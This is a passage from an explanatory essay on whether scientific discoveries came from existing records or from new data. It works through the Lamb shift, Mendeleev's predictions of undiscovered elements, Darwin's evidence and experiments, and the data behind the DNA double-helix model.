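In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford at Columbia avoided the problem by using microwaves to move atoms directly between nearby states. The blurring is proportional to the frequency, so at about 1,000 megahertz it is only about a hundredth of a megahertz. They fired electrons at a beam of hydrogen atoms to put some of them into the 2S₁/₂ state, which lasts long enough for an atom to cross the apparatus. These atoms knocked electrons out of a metal target, producing a small current. Microwaves of the right frequency moved the atoms into a P state, from which they fell to the lowest state almost at once, and the current dropped. Lamb and Retherford varied a magnetic field, noted where the current dropped, and found that the 2S₁/₂ state was about 1,000 megahertz higher than the 2P₁/₂ state. They relied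 on microwave techniques that engineers had developed for radar during the war.

Theorists already had a possible explanation. In 1930 Robert Oppenheimer had calculated how an electron's interaction with its own electromagnetic field should shift the energies of an atom, but the answer was infinite. Once he had a measured value to aim for, Hans Bethe found a way to subtract the infinite part and within weeks calculated a shift of 1,040 megahertz.

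## How far Mendeleev's table predicted beyond its data

The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev worked from far more data than the four numbers Balmer used to find his formula. Chemists in the 1860s knew about sixty elements, and *Challenges for the periodic systems of elements* (2019) puts the number of substances on record at about 12,000. In 1869 Mendeleev arranged the elements by atomic weight and found that similar ones recur at intervals. Lithium, sodium and potassium, for example, are all soft metals that react with water. His pattern had some empty places, and he described the unknown elements he thought belonged there.

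### Why the pattern appeared in the 1860s

Chemists could measure how much of one element combines with another, but they needed the compound's formula to turn this into an atomic weight. The oxygen in water weighs 8 times as much as the hydrogen. If a water molecule contains one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, but if it contains two hydrogen atoms, an oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much as each. Chemists disagreed about many such formulas. At a congress in Karlsruhe in 1860, the Italian chemist Stanislao Cannizzaro argued for a consistent way of determining them, and most chemists adopted his weights within a few years.

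Mendeleev, in *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, a lecture of 1889, showed what difference this made:

| Metal | Weight | Next metal | Cannizzaro's weight | Older figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 39 | Calcium | 40 | 20 |
| Rubidium | 85 | Strontium | 87 | 43.5 |
| Caesium | 133 | Barium | 137 | 68.5 |

When the elements are ordered by Cannizzaro's atomic weights, calcium, strontium and barium each come just after a metal of the potassium family. The older weights break this pattern because they put calcium between fluorine and sodium.

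Several other people noticed repeating properties among the elements during the same decade. The geologist Alexandre-Émile Béguyer de Chancourtois published a spiral arrangement in 1862, and the English chemists William Odling and John Newlands produced their own arrangements in the next few years. When Newlands presented his to the Chemical Society in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. According to *The legacy of Mendeleev and his periodic system* (2006), the German chemist Lothar Meyer developed a mature system at almost the same time as Mendeleev, but his most elaborate table came out late.

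So many people found the pattern soon after 1860 that the data had probably only just become good enough to show it. However, Cannizzaro had contributed an argument rather than new measurements, relying on Amedeo Avogadro's 1811 hypothesis that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules and on an 1819 rule about heat capacities. Chemists had therefore lacked agreement about how to interpret their measurements at least as much as they had lacked measurements. Mendeleev thought he had also needed recent work on rare elements such as vanadium and niobium. If so, his table came less than nine years after the data it needed.

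### Working out eka-silicon

Mendeleev estimated an element's properties by averaging those of its four neighbours, two in its column and two in its row. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, give his own example of selenium, whose weight chemists already knew to be about 79. Its neighbours are sulphur, tellurium, arsenic and bromine:

(32 + 127.5 + 75 + 80) / 4 ≈ 78.6

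He named one missing element eka-silicon, from the Sanskrit for "one", because it belonged one place below silicon. Tin comes below the gap and arsenic to the right. The place to the left was empty too, but he had already estimated a weight of 68 for the element there, eka-aluminium. The average is:

(28 + 118 + 68 + 75) / 4 ≈ 72

Using zinc, the nearest known element on the left, gives 71.5, so the second gap hardly matters.

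The same method works for *atomic volume*, the atomic weight divided by the density. The neighbours' values are about 12 for silicon, 16 for tin, 13 for arsenic and 11.5 for eka-aluminium, and their average is about 13. Mendeleev predicted 13, which for an atomic weight of 72 implies a density of about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre.

Mendeleev did not always follow his rule for predicting atomic weights. Scerri and Worrall calculate that it gives 70.9 for eka-aluminium, but he published "about 69", which was closer to the weight that chemists later measured. He was therefore using some further judgement that he never wrote down.

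Chemists found the three best-known elements that Mendeleev had predicted between 1875 and 1886. The table compares his predictions with modern values. The predicted densities of eka-boron and eka-silicon are his predicted atomic weights divided by his predicted atomic volumes.

| Predicted element | Found as | Weight: predicted | Weight: actual | Density: predicted | Density: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
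| Eka-aluminium | Gallium, 1875 | 68 | 69.7 | about 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Eka-boron | Scandium, 1879 | 44 | 45.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Eka-silicon | Germanium, 1886 | 72 | 72.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

Mendeleev also expected eka-silicon's oxide to have a density of about 4.7, and the measured figure was 4.703. He did less well with melting points. According to Scerri and Worrall, he expected gallium's to lie between those of aluminium (660°C) and indium (about 155°C), but gallium melts at 30°C. Averaging works only for properties that change smoothly across the table, and he had no theory for identifying them.

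Mendeleev's rivals had some success too. Odling had left spaces where gallium and germanium now stand, and Newlands had predicted an element of atomic weight 73, slightly closer to germanium's true weight than Mendeleev's 72.

### When the table contradicted a measurement

Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium from its spectrum without knowing of Mendeleev's prediction. He measured its density as 4.7, well below the predicted 6.0. *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* reports that after learning of the prediction he realised that sodium had contaminated his sample. A purer sample gave 5.935. Sodium is so light that about 5 per cent by weight would have been enough to cause the error.

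Mendeleev also used the table to correct atomic weights. Chemists calculated an atomic weight by multiplying an element's combining weight by its *valence*, the number of hydrogen atoms that one of its atoms can combine with or replace. Beryllium's combining weight is about 4.6, so its atomic weight was about 9 if its valence was 2, or 14 if it was 3. Many chemists preferred 14, but that would have put beryllium between carbon and nitrogen, two elements it did not resemble and which had no gap between them. A weight of 9 fitted a gap between lithium and boron.

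The Swedish chemists Lars Fredrik Nilson and Otto Pettersson, who had earlier supported a valence of 3 for beryllium, settled the question by measuring the density of beryllium chloride vapour. By Avogadro's hypothesis, a gas's density gives its molecular weight, which should be about 80 for a valence of 2 and 120 for a valence of 3. The measured density gave a weight of about 80, so the valence was 2. Mendeleev considered this result as important as the discovery of scandium. He also doubled uranium's atomic weight from 120 to 240, and later work supported him.

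Mendeleev was wrong about tellurium's atomic weight. Its chemistry puts it before iodine, but its measured weight was 128 and iodine's was about 127, so he insisted that tellurium must weigh between 123 and 126. His prediction helped lead the chemist Bohuslav Brauner to report a value of about 125 in 1883. The modern figure is 127.6.

Mendeleev was usually right when he corrected an atomic weight by changing the element's valence, but usually wrong when he changed its combining weight. This is probably because changing the valence changes the atomic weight a lot, as from 14 to 9 for beryllium, so even a rough pattern is enough to tell which value is right. To correct a weight by two or three units, he had to assume, wrongly, that the elements follow the order of their atomic weights exactly.

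### Elements that do not exist

Mendeleev's three famous predictions, gallium, scandium and germanium, give too favourable a picture of his record. Scerri and Worrall list nine others that were later confirmed or refuted. Five correspond to real elements: technetium, rhenium, polonium, francium and protactinium. The other four, eka-caesium, eka-niobium, "coronium" and an element of the ether, do not exist. In total, eight of the twelve predictions succeeded.

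How many of Mendeleev's predictions succeeded depends on what counts as a success. *The process of discovery* accepts only eka-manganese (technetium) from a list of six further predictions he made in 1871, and calls the others inaccurate. Yet the atomic weights he predicted for francium, protactinium and rhenium were within about 2 per cent of the modern values. Eka-caesium and eka-niobium failed because he expected ordinary rows where the rare earths, a long run of very similar metals, belong.

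Physicists once supposed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. In 1904 Mendeleev proposed that it was an extremely light gas, and tried to calculate its atomic weight from the noble gases, which hardly react with anything. Xenon is 1.56 times as heavy as krypton, krypton 2.15 times as heavy as argon, and argon about 9.5 times as heavy as helium. He guessed that the next ratio would be 23.6:

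4 / 23.6 ≈ 0.17

Mendeleev could base his prediction of eka-silicon on known elements on three sides, but he placed the ether element beyond the edge of the table, where nothing constrained his guess. Einstein's special relativity removed the need for an ether in 1905. Mendeleev's 1904 table also suggested six new elements between hydrogen and lithium, none of which exists. Counting those as well lowers his record to eight correct predictions out of eighteen.

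He did not foresee the noble gases themselves. A missing element leaves a visible gap only if chemists already know others in its column, and in 1869 they knew none in this one. When Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay described argon in 1895, its molecular weight of about 40 raised a problem. To find out how many atoms each molecule contained, they used the speed of sound in the gas to calculate γ, the ratio of the heat needed to warm it at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. The share of the molecules' energy that goes into moving from place to place is:

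(3/2)(γ − 1)

Nitrogen's ratio of specific heats, γ, is 1.4, which means that 60% of its molecules' heat energy is in movement from place to place. The rest is in rotation, because each molecule has two atoms. For argon, γ was 1.66, so almost all the energy was in movement from place to place, and the molecules had to be single atoms. Argon's atomic weight was therefore the same as its molecular weight, about 40, and the table had no place for it. Mendeleev suggested that argon was nitrogen in molecules of three atoms.

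Ramsay instead added a column between the halogens (chlorine's family) and the potassium family. The new column implied another gas with a weight of about 20, and in 1898 he and Morris Travers found neon. Mendeleev called the column a "glorious confirmation" of his law. Scerri and Worrall agree that it was a real test, because each gas had to fall between its neighbours by weight. But argon, at 39.9, is heavier than potassium, at 39.1. Mendeleev's 1904 table gives argon's weight as 38.

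### What chemistry could not explain

Mendeleev knew that the properties of elements recur, but he didn't know why. He also could not tell how many elements were missing, because atomic weights rise unevenly. In his 1904 table, the increases in atomic weight from each element to the next, from potassium to manganese, are 1.0, 4.0, 4.0, 3.3, 0.7 and 2.9. The French chemist Adolphe Wurtz pointed out in 1881 that cobalt and nickel have almost the same atomic weight, so if chemists had not known of cobalt, they would not have predicted it from the table.

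Henry Moseley, a physicist who had worked in Rutherford's laboratory, found a better way to order the elements in 1913. He fired electrons at samples of different elements and used a crystal to separate the X-rays they gave off by wavelength. For each element's strongest line, the frequency ν closely followed:

ν = ¾cR(N − 1)²

Here c is the speed of light, R is Rydberg's constant and N is a whole number that goes up by one from each element to the next. This *atomic number* is the number of units of positive charge on the nucleus. Putting in the value of R from Balmer's formula and rearranging gives N from the wavelength in ångströms:

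N = 1 + √(1215 / wavelength)

Cobalt's X-ray line is at 1.790 ångströms and nickel's is at 1.659, which give atomic numbers of 27.1 and 28.1. Cobalt therefore comes first, although it is slightly heavier, and no element can lie between them. X-rays also give 52 for tellurium and 53 for iodine. Tellurium weighs more than iodine because an atomic weight is an average over *isotopes*, atoms with the same nuclear charge but different masses, and natural tellurium contains a large share of heavy ones.

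In 1914 Moseley listed 43, 61 and 75 as the numbers of undiscovered elements, two of which were the relatives of manganese that Mendeleev had predicted. Atomic weights could not have settled the order of the elements, because weight only roughly follows nuclear charge. Physicists discovered how to spread out X-rays with crystals only in 1912, and Moseley needed about a year after that to apply the technique. Quantum theory later explained why properties recur by showing how electrons arrange themselves around the nucleus.

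### What persuaded chemists

Philosophers disagree about whether chemists accepted the table because it predicted new elements or because it fitted the known ones. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) argues that they accepted it because of the predictions. Maher imagines someone who watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and then guesses the hundredth. Nobody would give the guess more than an even chance. But if someone else had called all 99 correctly in advance, we would trust their next call, because the odds against doing so by luck are about 6 × 10²⁹ to one. Maher thinks the discovery of gallium and scandium, which Mendeleev had predicted, similarly showed that he had a reliable method, whereas fitting 62 known elements had not.

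The comparison with coin tosses understates how well the known elements supported Mendeleev's table. Anyone can recite tosses they have seen, but Mendeleev could not make chemical properties recur just by sorting elements by weight. He could, however, change the lengths of rows and dispute atomic weights that did not fit, so the match was weaker evidence than it looked.

Maher cites the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society awarded to Mendeleev in 1882, after chemists had found two of the elements he predicted. But Mendeleev shared the medal with Meyer, who had predicted no new elements. The citation praised the "marvellous regularity" among known elements and did not mention the new ones.

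The historian Stephen Brush surveyed journals and textbooks from 1871 to 1890. Mentions of the periodic law rose sharply after the discovery of gallium, which supports Maher's view. But Scerri and Worrall point out that only 65 of the 197 journal articles that mentioned the law also mentioned its successful predictions. Of the 76 textbooks, 43 did. Brush concluded that chemists accepted the law mainly because it fit the known elements, then because of the corrected atomic weights, and then because of the new elements. He also thought that each predicted element counted for more than a known one, though there were far fewer predicted elements.

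These counts are weak evidence either way, because a chemist convinced by gallium might have had no reason to mention it in an article on another subject, and more people would have been discussing the law by 1880 even without new elements. In 1877, the chemist William Crookes was awaiting eka-silicon "with anxious interest" for what it would reveal about the theory, but he also found "powerful support" in the way known families of elements fell into place.

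*Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* argues that the corrected weights should count as predictions because nobody knew in advance whether they would prove right. This strengthens the case for prediction, but Akeroyd (2010), in *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions*, weakens it with evidence that the discoverers of gallium and scandium had expected such elements from an older method, which grouped similar elements in threes. If so, the discoveries favoured Mendeleev's table over that method less than they seemed to.

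Scerri and Worrall also observe that de Boisbaudran could have found gallium in 1868, before Mendeleev published his table. They think it would be bizarre to count gallium as much weaker evidence for the table just because it happened to be found earlier. They are right if Mendeleev would have drawn up the same table anyway. But if he had known of gallium, chemists could not have been sure whether he had arranged the rows to fit it. They could rule that out because de Boisbaudran found gallium six years after Mendeleev's first table.

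## Whether Darwin and the discoverers of the double helix worked from fixed records

Mendeleev took most of his atomic weights from other chemists. Charles Darwin and, a century later, James Watson and Francis Crick also built theories mainly from other people's findings. Darwin explained how species change, and Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA, the molecule that carries hereditary information. Darwin also spent years on his own experiments, and some of the measurements Watson and Crick relied on were only months old and still unpublished. Both achievements are nevertheless often cited as examples of reasoning from existing data.

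### The findings behind natural selection

Darwin sailed round the world on HMS *Beagle* from 1831 to 1836 and came home with thousands of specimens, many of which specialists had to identify for him. In 1837 the ornithologist John Gould found that some small birds from the Galápagos Islands, which Darwin had taken for a mixture of finches, wrens and blackbirds, were all closely related finches. He also found that mockingbirds from different islands belonged to three species. The anatomist Richard Owen found that Darwin's South American fossils included extinct giant relatives of animals that still live there, such as sloths.

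These results suggested that new species descend from older ones in the same region. Darwin could not go back for more specimens, so his collection was a fixed dataset. He had not labelled most of his finches by island, so he had to rely on birds that his shipmates had labelled more carefully.

The specimens did not show what makes species change. Darwin knew that breeders alter animals and plants by choosing which ones to breed from, but he could not see what would do the choosing in the wild. In September 1838 he read Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which argues that people multiply faster than their food supply. If each pair of animals left two pairs of surviving offspring, one pair would become a million pairs in 20 generations. No species grows like that for long, so most offspring must die young or fail to breed. Darwin now had the premises of an argument:

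1. Every species produces more offspring than can survive.
2. Members of the same species differ slightly from one another.
3. Offspring inherit some of these differences.
4. Some inherited differences affect an individual's chances of surviving and breeding.

It follows that helpful differences become more common, which Darwin called natural selection. Suppose one animal in a thousand has a trait that lets it leave 1 per cent more offspring than the others, and that its offspring inherit the trait unchanged. The ratio of animals with the trait to animals without it grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. With ln for the natural logarithm, the trait reaches half the population after:

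ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694 generations

*Why didn't Darwin discover Mendel's laws?* (2009) traces Darwin's trust in small changes over long periods to the geologist Charles Lyell.

Darwin had the theory less than two years after Gould's report and forty years after Malthus first published his essay. None of its premises depended on an experiment of his own. However, the breeders' knowledge was not a fixed dataset, because Darwin could ask breeders for more. In 1839 he sent out a printed list of questions about breeding.

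Alfred Russel Wallace independently reached the same theory of natural selection in 1858. He made his living by collecting animals, first in the Amazon and then in the islands of South-East Asia, and he too had been thinking about Malthus. He sent an essay on the theory to Darwin, who had not yet published anything on the subject. Wallace had not seen Darwin's notes, so the necessary evidence must have been available to other people, though probably not to everyone, since both men had spent years in the tropics comparing the animals of neighbouring places. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, had described natural selection in 1831, in an appendix to a book about timber for warships, but he offered little evidence and hardly anyone noticed.

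### What Darwin added

Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, 21 years after reading Malthus. He spent eight of those years, from 1846 to 1854, dissecting barnacles, many of them on loan from museums and other collectors. He found that barnacles of the same species varied in almost every part, which supported his premise that individuals of a species differ. In this report's terms, the dissections were targeted observations.

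Darwin's work on pigeons was experimental. He counted at least 150 varieties kept by fanciers, some with fan-shaped tails and some with inflated throats. People who thought species never change doubted that all of these could have come from one wild bird. Darwin crossed breeds that looked nothing like a wild rock dove and got some offspring with the rock dove's plumage. This is hard to explain unless the breeds descend from the rock dove.

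Darwin also had to explain how the same plant could live on both sides of a sea if each species arose only once. Perhaps seeds floated across, but Darwin Online's text of the *Origin* records that nobody knew how well seeds resist salt water until he tried it with the botanist Miles Berkeley. Of the 87 kinds they soaked, 64 germinated after 28 days, and a few survived 137 days. Most fresh plants soon sank. Darwin therefore dried 94 kinds, with ripe fruit, and found that 18 of them floated for more than 28 days. Combining the two results gives the share of plants whose seeds could make a four-week crossing:

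64/87 × 18/94 ≈ 0.14

Darwin took the average speed of Atlantic currents as 33 miles a day and estimated that about one plant in seven could cross 924 miles of sea. He multiplied the share of plants that floated long enough by the share that survived salt water. This assumes that plants that float well survive salt water as often as others do, which he had not tested, and he admitted that the two trials did not use all the same species. Even a much lower figure would have answered the objection that plants could not have reached islands by sea, since a plant needs to reach an island only once.

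Darwin's experiment with soaked seeds answered an objection to common descent but was not evidence for natural selection, and the same is largely true of his work with pigeons. He thought of his theory without needing either experiment, but he needed both to defend it because critics raised questions that no published record could answer.

### The snapdragons

Darwin's argument depended on inheritance, which he could not explain. He wrote in the *Origin* that "we are profoundly ignorant" of why one part varies more than another (quoted in Friends of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*). This mattered because many naturalists thought that offspring blend their parents' traits. If an unusual animal and all its descendants mated with ordinary ones, each generation would halve the unusual trait. After ten generations only 1/1,024 of it would remain, leaving almost nothing for selection to act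 on. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised an objection of this kind in 1867.

Darwin had collected breeders' reports for decades, but they conflicted. He compared many of them in *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868, online at Project Gutenberg). One breeder claimed that silk-fowl, a breed of chicken, never pass on their silky feathers when crossed with other breeds, but another had raised three silky birds from such a cross. Silky fantail pigeons almost always passed the trait on. Darwin concluded that the power to transmit a trait to crossbred offspring seems to act "quite capriciously".

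The same book describes an experiment by Darwin that came close to revealing the rule. Common snapdragons have lopsided flowers, but some plants have *peloric* flowers, which are the same all the way round. He crossed the two kinds in both directions and raised two large beds of seedlings, none of which was peloric. He let these plants seed themselves. In the next generation, 88 plants were common, 37 were peloric and two were in between. He also fertilised peloric plants with their own pollen, and all sixteen offspring that survived the winter were peloric.

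Gregor Mendel, whose 1866 paper on peas most biologists overlooked until 1900, had an explanation for results like these. Each plant has two copies of a hereditary factor, one from each parent. Here C is the factor for the common form and p is the factor for the peloric one. The crossed plants are all Cp, so if a single C is enough to make a flower common, they all look common. Their offspring are CC, Cp, pC or pp in equal numbers, so three in four look common.

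Mendel's law predicts about 94 common and 31 peloric plants out of 125, not counting the two intermediate plants. Chance alone would produce a deviation as large as Darwin's about one time in four, so his counts are consistent with the law. But they fit a ratio of two to one, which predicts 83 and 42, slightly better. Someone without a theory would have had no reason to round Darwin's ratio of 2.4 up to 3. Distinguishing the two ratios reliably would have taken several hundred plants.

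A better test would have been to keep the seed of each of the 88 common plants separate. By Mendel's law, about a third of the plants should have only common offspring, and the rest should have some peloric ones. Darwin had the plants and the skill to do this, but he had no hypothesis that would have led him to try it.

Darwin interpreted the result, though not the ratio, whereas *Why didn't Darwin discover Mendel's laws?* states that he gave the numbers no further comment. He thought the plants had two opposed tendencies and that the peloric one had gained strength by missing a generation. The article is more convincing about why he went no further. He believed evolution works on tiny differences and regarded abrupt changes such as peloric flowers as oddities of little importance. Differences in size or weight, which he measured in great numbers, depend on many hereditary factors and do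 not produce simple ratios.

In 1864 the botanist Joseph Hooker told Darwin about the hybrids of Charles Naudin, who had come close to Mendel's conclusions. According to *The power of stories in Pediatrics and Genetics*, Darwin replied, "I cannot think it will hold", because he saw the return of parental traits as part of a wider tendency for ancestral traits to reappear. The prior assumptions that had helped him find natural selection led him away from the correct explanation of inheritance.

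### What Watson and Crick had to work with

By 1950 chemists knew most of what DNA consists of, but nobody knew how its chains were arranged. Each chain has a backbone of alternating sugars and phosphates, and each sugar has one of four bases attached: adenine, thymine, guanine or cytosine. Oswald Avery had found that DNA could change the inherited traits of bacteria, though many biochemists still thought that genes were made of protein.

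Watson and Crick worked at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge and took no X-ray photographs of DNA themselves. The most useful ones came from King's College London, where Rosalind Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling were studying it. Maurice Wilkins, who had begun the work with Gosling, was in the same unit. Klug, in *The Discovery of the DNA Double Helix*, drew on Franklin's notebooks to trace who found what. The main items were these:

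| Finding | Who supplied it | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Adenine and thymine occur in equal amounts, and so do guanine and cytosine | Erwin Chargaff | A check on how the bases pair |
| Phosphates lie on the outside | Franklin | Which way the chains face |
| Spacings of 34 and 3.4 ångströms | Franklin and Gosling | The length of a turn and the gap between bases |
| The symmetry of DNA crystals | Franklin, in a 1952 report to the Medical Research Council (MRC) | Two chains running in opposite directions |
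| The correct chemical forms of the bases | Jerry Donohue | Which bases can pair |

Franklin got clear photographs by doing an experiment. She used a series of salt solutions to control the humidity around a DNA fibre and found that DNA changes abruptly from a drier A form to a wetter B form at about 75 per cent humidity. Earlier workers had mostly photographed mixtures of the two forms without knowing it, so even a brilliant scientist studying their pictures would have been trying to find one structure in the overlapping patterns of two.

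Good photographs were not enough, though. *The discovery of hydrogen bonds in DNA* reports that in 1951 Elwyn Beighton, at Leeds, took a clear photograph with the cross shape that a helix produces, almost a year before the more famous one from King's, but it did not lead to a successful model.

### From two spacings to ten bases a turn

An X-ray photograph of DNA shows a pattern of spots, which forms when the atoms scatter the rays and the scattered waves combine. The film records the strength of each wave but not how its peaks line up with those of the others, so nobody can calculate the structure directly from the spots. Watson and Crick instead built a model that obeyed the rules of chemistry and checked whether it would produce the pattern.

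Gosling took the best-known photograph, number 51, under Franklin's guidance in May 1952. It shows a cross made of short streaks in horizontal rows. The distance between rows shows that the B form repeats every 34 ångströms along the fibre. A strong spot directly above the centre comes from flat bases stacked 3.4 ångströms apart. If each chain makes one turn per repeat, the number of bases in a turn is:

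34 / 3.4 = 10

Each base is then turned 360°/10 = 36° from the one below.

But the photograph does not show that a chain makes a full turn in 34 ångströms. Watson first tried two chains running in the same direction, each making a full turn every 68 ångströms, with 20 bases per turn. He set them half a turn apart, so that moving up 34 ångströms would bring each chain to where the other had been. This model also repeats every 34 ångströms, but each base turns only 18° from its neighbour.

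Watson found it hard to build. If the phosphorus atoms are 10 ångströms from the axis, as in the final model, the distance between neighbouring ones on a chain is:

√((20 sin(θ/2))² + 3.4²)

Neighbouring phosphates on a DNA chain are 7.1 ångströms apart if the angle between them around the helix axis is 36°. At 18° they are only 4.6 ångströms apart, which leaves little room for the sugar between them.

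### Why the chains run in opposite directions

The MRC report gave the A form's symmetry, which crystallographers call C2. A crystal with this symmetry looks the same after a half-turn about a certain axis, which in DNA lies at right angles to the fibre.

A DNA chain has a direction, because each sugar is linked differently to the phosphates on either side of it. A half-turn about a horizontal axis makes upward chains run downward, so the crystal can look the same afterwards only if it has equal numbers of each. Franklin's density measurements allowed either two or three chains for each repeating point of the crystal. Three cannot divide equally into up and down, so there had to be two, running in opposite directions. The argument applies only to the backbones, since the order of the bases differs between the chains.

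Crick assumed that the B form kept this arrangement, so Watson's chains with a 68-ångström turn could not be right. Moving up by half a turn would put an upward chain where a downward one had been, and the structure would not look the same. Each chain therefore had to make a complete turn in 34 ångströms. Crick changed the angle to 36°, and Watson found the new chains easier to build.

Franklin had determined the symmetry long before and mentioned it in a talk in November 1951, which Watson attended. Neither saw what it implied, and the scientists at King's had this decisive measurement for fifteen months without making the inference. Crick made it, partly because he was studying haemoglobin crystals with the same symmetry. Franklin later told Klug that she could have kicked herself for missing it.

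### Three models that failed

Within about a week of that talk, Watson and Crick built their first model, which had three chains with the phosphates in the middle and the bases pointing outwards. Phosphates in DNA have negative charges and repel one another, so Watson and Crick added positive ions to hold them together. Franklin came to see the model and asked where the water was. Watson had misunderstood her figures and told Crick that DNA held much less water than she had found. She had also argued in the talk that the phosphates were on the outside, where water can reach them. The model failed because Watson and Crick had misunderstood or ignored existing evidence.

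In January 1953 Linus Pauling, the leading structural chemist of the time, proposed another three-chain model with the phosphates in the middle. He left a hydrogen atom on each phosphate, which removes the charge that would make the phosphates repel each other. But in *Molecular Structure of Nucleic Acids*, Watson and Crick (1953) objected that the fibres in the photographs contain a salt of DNA, which has lost these hydrogens, and that some of Pauling's atoms were too close together.

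Pauling's attempt is the closest this history comes to a test of the published records alone. He was a highly skilled model builder and had found the helix in proteins that way in 1951, but he did not have the new photographs or measurements from King's. Klug remarks that he was "not a magician, who could manage without data". The lack of data only partly explains his failure, since he could have avoided the mistake about hydrogen with chemistry he knew well.

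Bruce Fraser, a student at King's, had put the phosphates on the outside in late 1951 but also used three chains. According to King's College London, people there thought the density and water content of DNA indicated three. Such estimates are easy to get wrong. If water makes up a third of a fibre's mass and someone counts that water as DNA, two chains will look like three.

Michael Creeth, a student at Nottingham, had already drawn DNA as two chains held together by hydrogen bonds in 1948. *The discovery of hydrogen bonds in DNA* points out that his chains were not helical and that he did not have the right base pairs. He had proposed part of the answer but had no measurements good enough to choose it over other structures.

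### Fitting the bases together

With the backbones in place, Watson had to fit two bases into each layer of the helix. Adenine and guanine have two rings of atoms, while the smaller thymine and cytosine have one. He first tried pairing each base with its own kind, but two large bases need more room than two small ones, so the distance between the backbones would have varied.

In the last week of February 1953 Donohue, a chemist who shared an office with Watson and Crick, told Watson that he was using the wrong forms of the bases. Each base can exist in forms that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom, and that position determines where the base can make a hydrogen bond. Watson switched to the forms that Donohue recommended. In these forms, adenine bonded with thymine and guanine with cytosine, and the two pairs had almost exactly the same shape.

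If adenine always pairs with thymine, DNA must contain equal amounts of both, as Chargaff had found. In Klug's account, Watson found the pairing from the shapes of the bases, and the agreement with Chargaff's results followed from it. The model accommodated those results, which were already in print, but it also explained why the amounts should be equal, which nothing else did.

By 28 February Crick was telling people in a Cambridge pub that he and Watson had found the secret of life. This was about nine months after the photograph was taken and less than three weeks after Max Perutz, a member of the MRC committee, passed on the report. Although these data were recent, Donohue's correction came from chemistry and required no new measurement of DNA.

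### How much of the structure was Franklin's

Watson and Crick wrote in April 1953 that their structure "rests mainly though not entirely on published experimental data and stereochemical arguments". (Stereochemistry is the study of how atoms are arranged in space.) But a year later they said that without the data from King's College London, their structure would have been "most unlikely, if not impossible". The later statement fits the history better. Elkin (2003), in *Rosalind Franklin and the Double Helix*, likewise concludes that they could not have proposed the structure so early in 1953 without those data.

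Watson's 1968 memoir presented the discovery as a race. In it, Wilkins shows Watson Photograph 51 without Franklin's knowledge, and Watson immediately grasps what she has missed. The biographers Matthew Cobb and Nathaniel Comfort challenged this version in 2023. The University of Manchester's *Rosalind Franklin’s contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted* (2023) reports that they regard Franklin as "an equal member of a quartet who solved the double helix".

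Science News' *What was Rosalind Franklin's true role in the discovery* describes evidence about Franklin's role in discovering the double helix. In 1953 the journalist Joan Bruce drafted an article for *Time* that presented the two laboratories as partners, and sent it to Franklin for checking. In January of that year Pauline Cowan, a student at King's, told Crick about a talk that Franklin and Gosling were giving, adding that he might not want to come because Perutz knew the results anyway. That summer Franklin presented the structure at a Royal Society exhibition under everyone's names. Cobb notes that she knew the B form was some kind of helix but, as a crystallographer, preferred the A form because it gave sharper pictures.

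The documents are good evidence that Franklin understood her data and did not feel robbed, but weaker evidence that she was collaborating before the discovery. Cowan's letter shows what Cowan thought Perutz knew, but not that Franklin agreed to let Crick use it. Klug writes that Franklin did not know in February that Watson and Crick had gone back to building models.

Cobb also thinks Watson and Crick used the report mainly to check structures they had reached by trial and error. Klug gives it a larger role, because Crick inferred from the symmetry that he should reverse one chain and change the angle. These accounts are partly compatible, because a measurement used to check models can also make the search succeed if it eliminates most of them.

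Franklin preferred to collect data before building models, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The DNA Riddle*. This was slower, but by 24 February she had concluded that both forms of DNA had two chains, and a draft of 17 March describes a double helix with the backbones on the outside. She had not yet found the base pairs or realised that the chains of the B form run in opposite directions. Crick and Klug agreed that she would have solved the structure, though her results would have come out gradually.

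### What the model left to experiment

Watson and Crick wrote that their structure "must be regarded as unproved" until it was checked against more exact results. Franklin and Gosling showed in July 1953 that two helical chains fitted their measurements of the A form. Wilkins and his colleagues then spent about seven years making better fibres and photographs and refining the model.

Arthur Kornberg's laboratory tested chemically whether the two chains of DNA run in opposite directions. If one chain contains adenine followed by guanine (AG), the bases opposite are thymine and cytosine. These read CT if the other chain runs the opposite way and TC if it runs the same way. Chains that run in opposite directions must therefore have as many CTs as AGs in the whole molecule, and as many CAs as TGs. In 1961 the laboratory reported that these counts matched in DNA from a variety of sources. Nobody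 had made the counts when Watson and Crick built their model, so the model had predicted the result.

The pairing also suggested how cells copy DNA. If the chains separate, each can serve as a template for a new partner. The structure made this plausible but did not prove it. A cell might instead leave the old molecule whole and make an entirely new one, or break up the old chains and scatter the pieces among the copies. X-ray photographs could not distinguish these possibilities, because all three produce the same double helix.

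Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl found a way to tell old DNA from new in 1958. They grew bacteria for many generations on a heavy form of nitrogen, which made the DNA denser than usual, and then moved them to ordinary nitrogen. They took samples as the bacteria multiplied and spun the DNA in a salt solution until it settled into bands according to density. The three ways of copying give different bands:

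| How the cell copies DNA | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| The old molecule stays whole | Half heavy, half light | A quarter heavy, three-quarters light |
| Each old chain gets a new partner | All halfway between | Half halfway, half light |
| Old pieces scatter among all the copies | All halfway between | All a quarter of the way from light to heavy |

After one generation, Meselson and Stahl found a single band of DNA halfway between heavy and light, so the old molecule had not stayed whole. After two generations, they found equal amounts of halfway and light DNA. This ruled out the possibility that the old DNA was scattered among all the new molecules, and left the copying mechanism that Watson and Crick had suggested.

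## Discoveries found in data recorded years earlier

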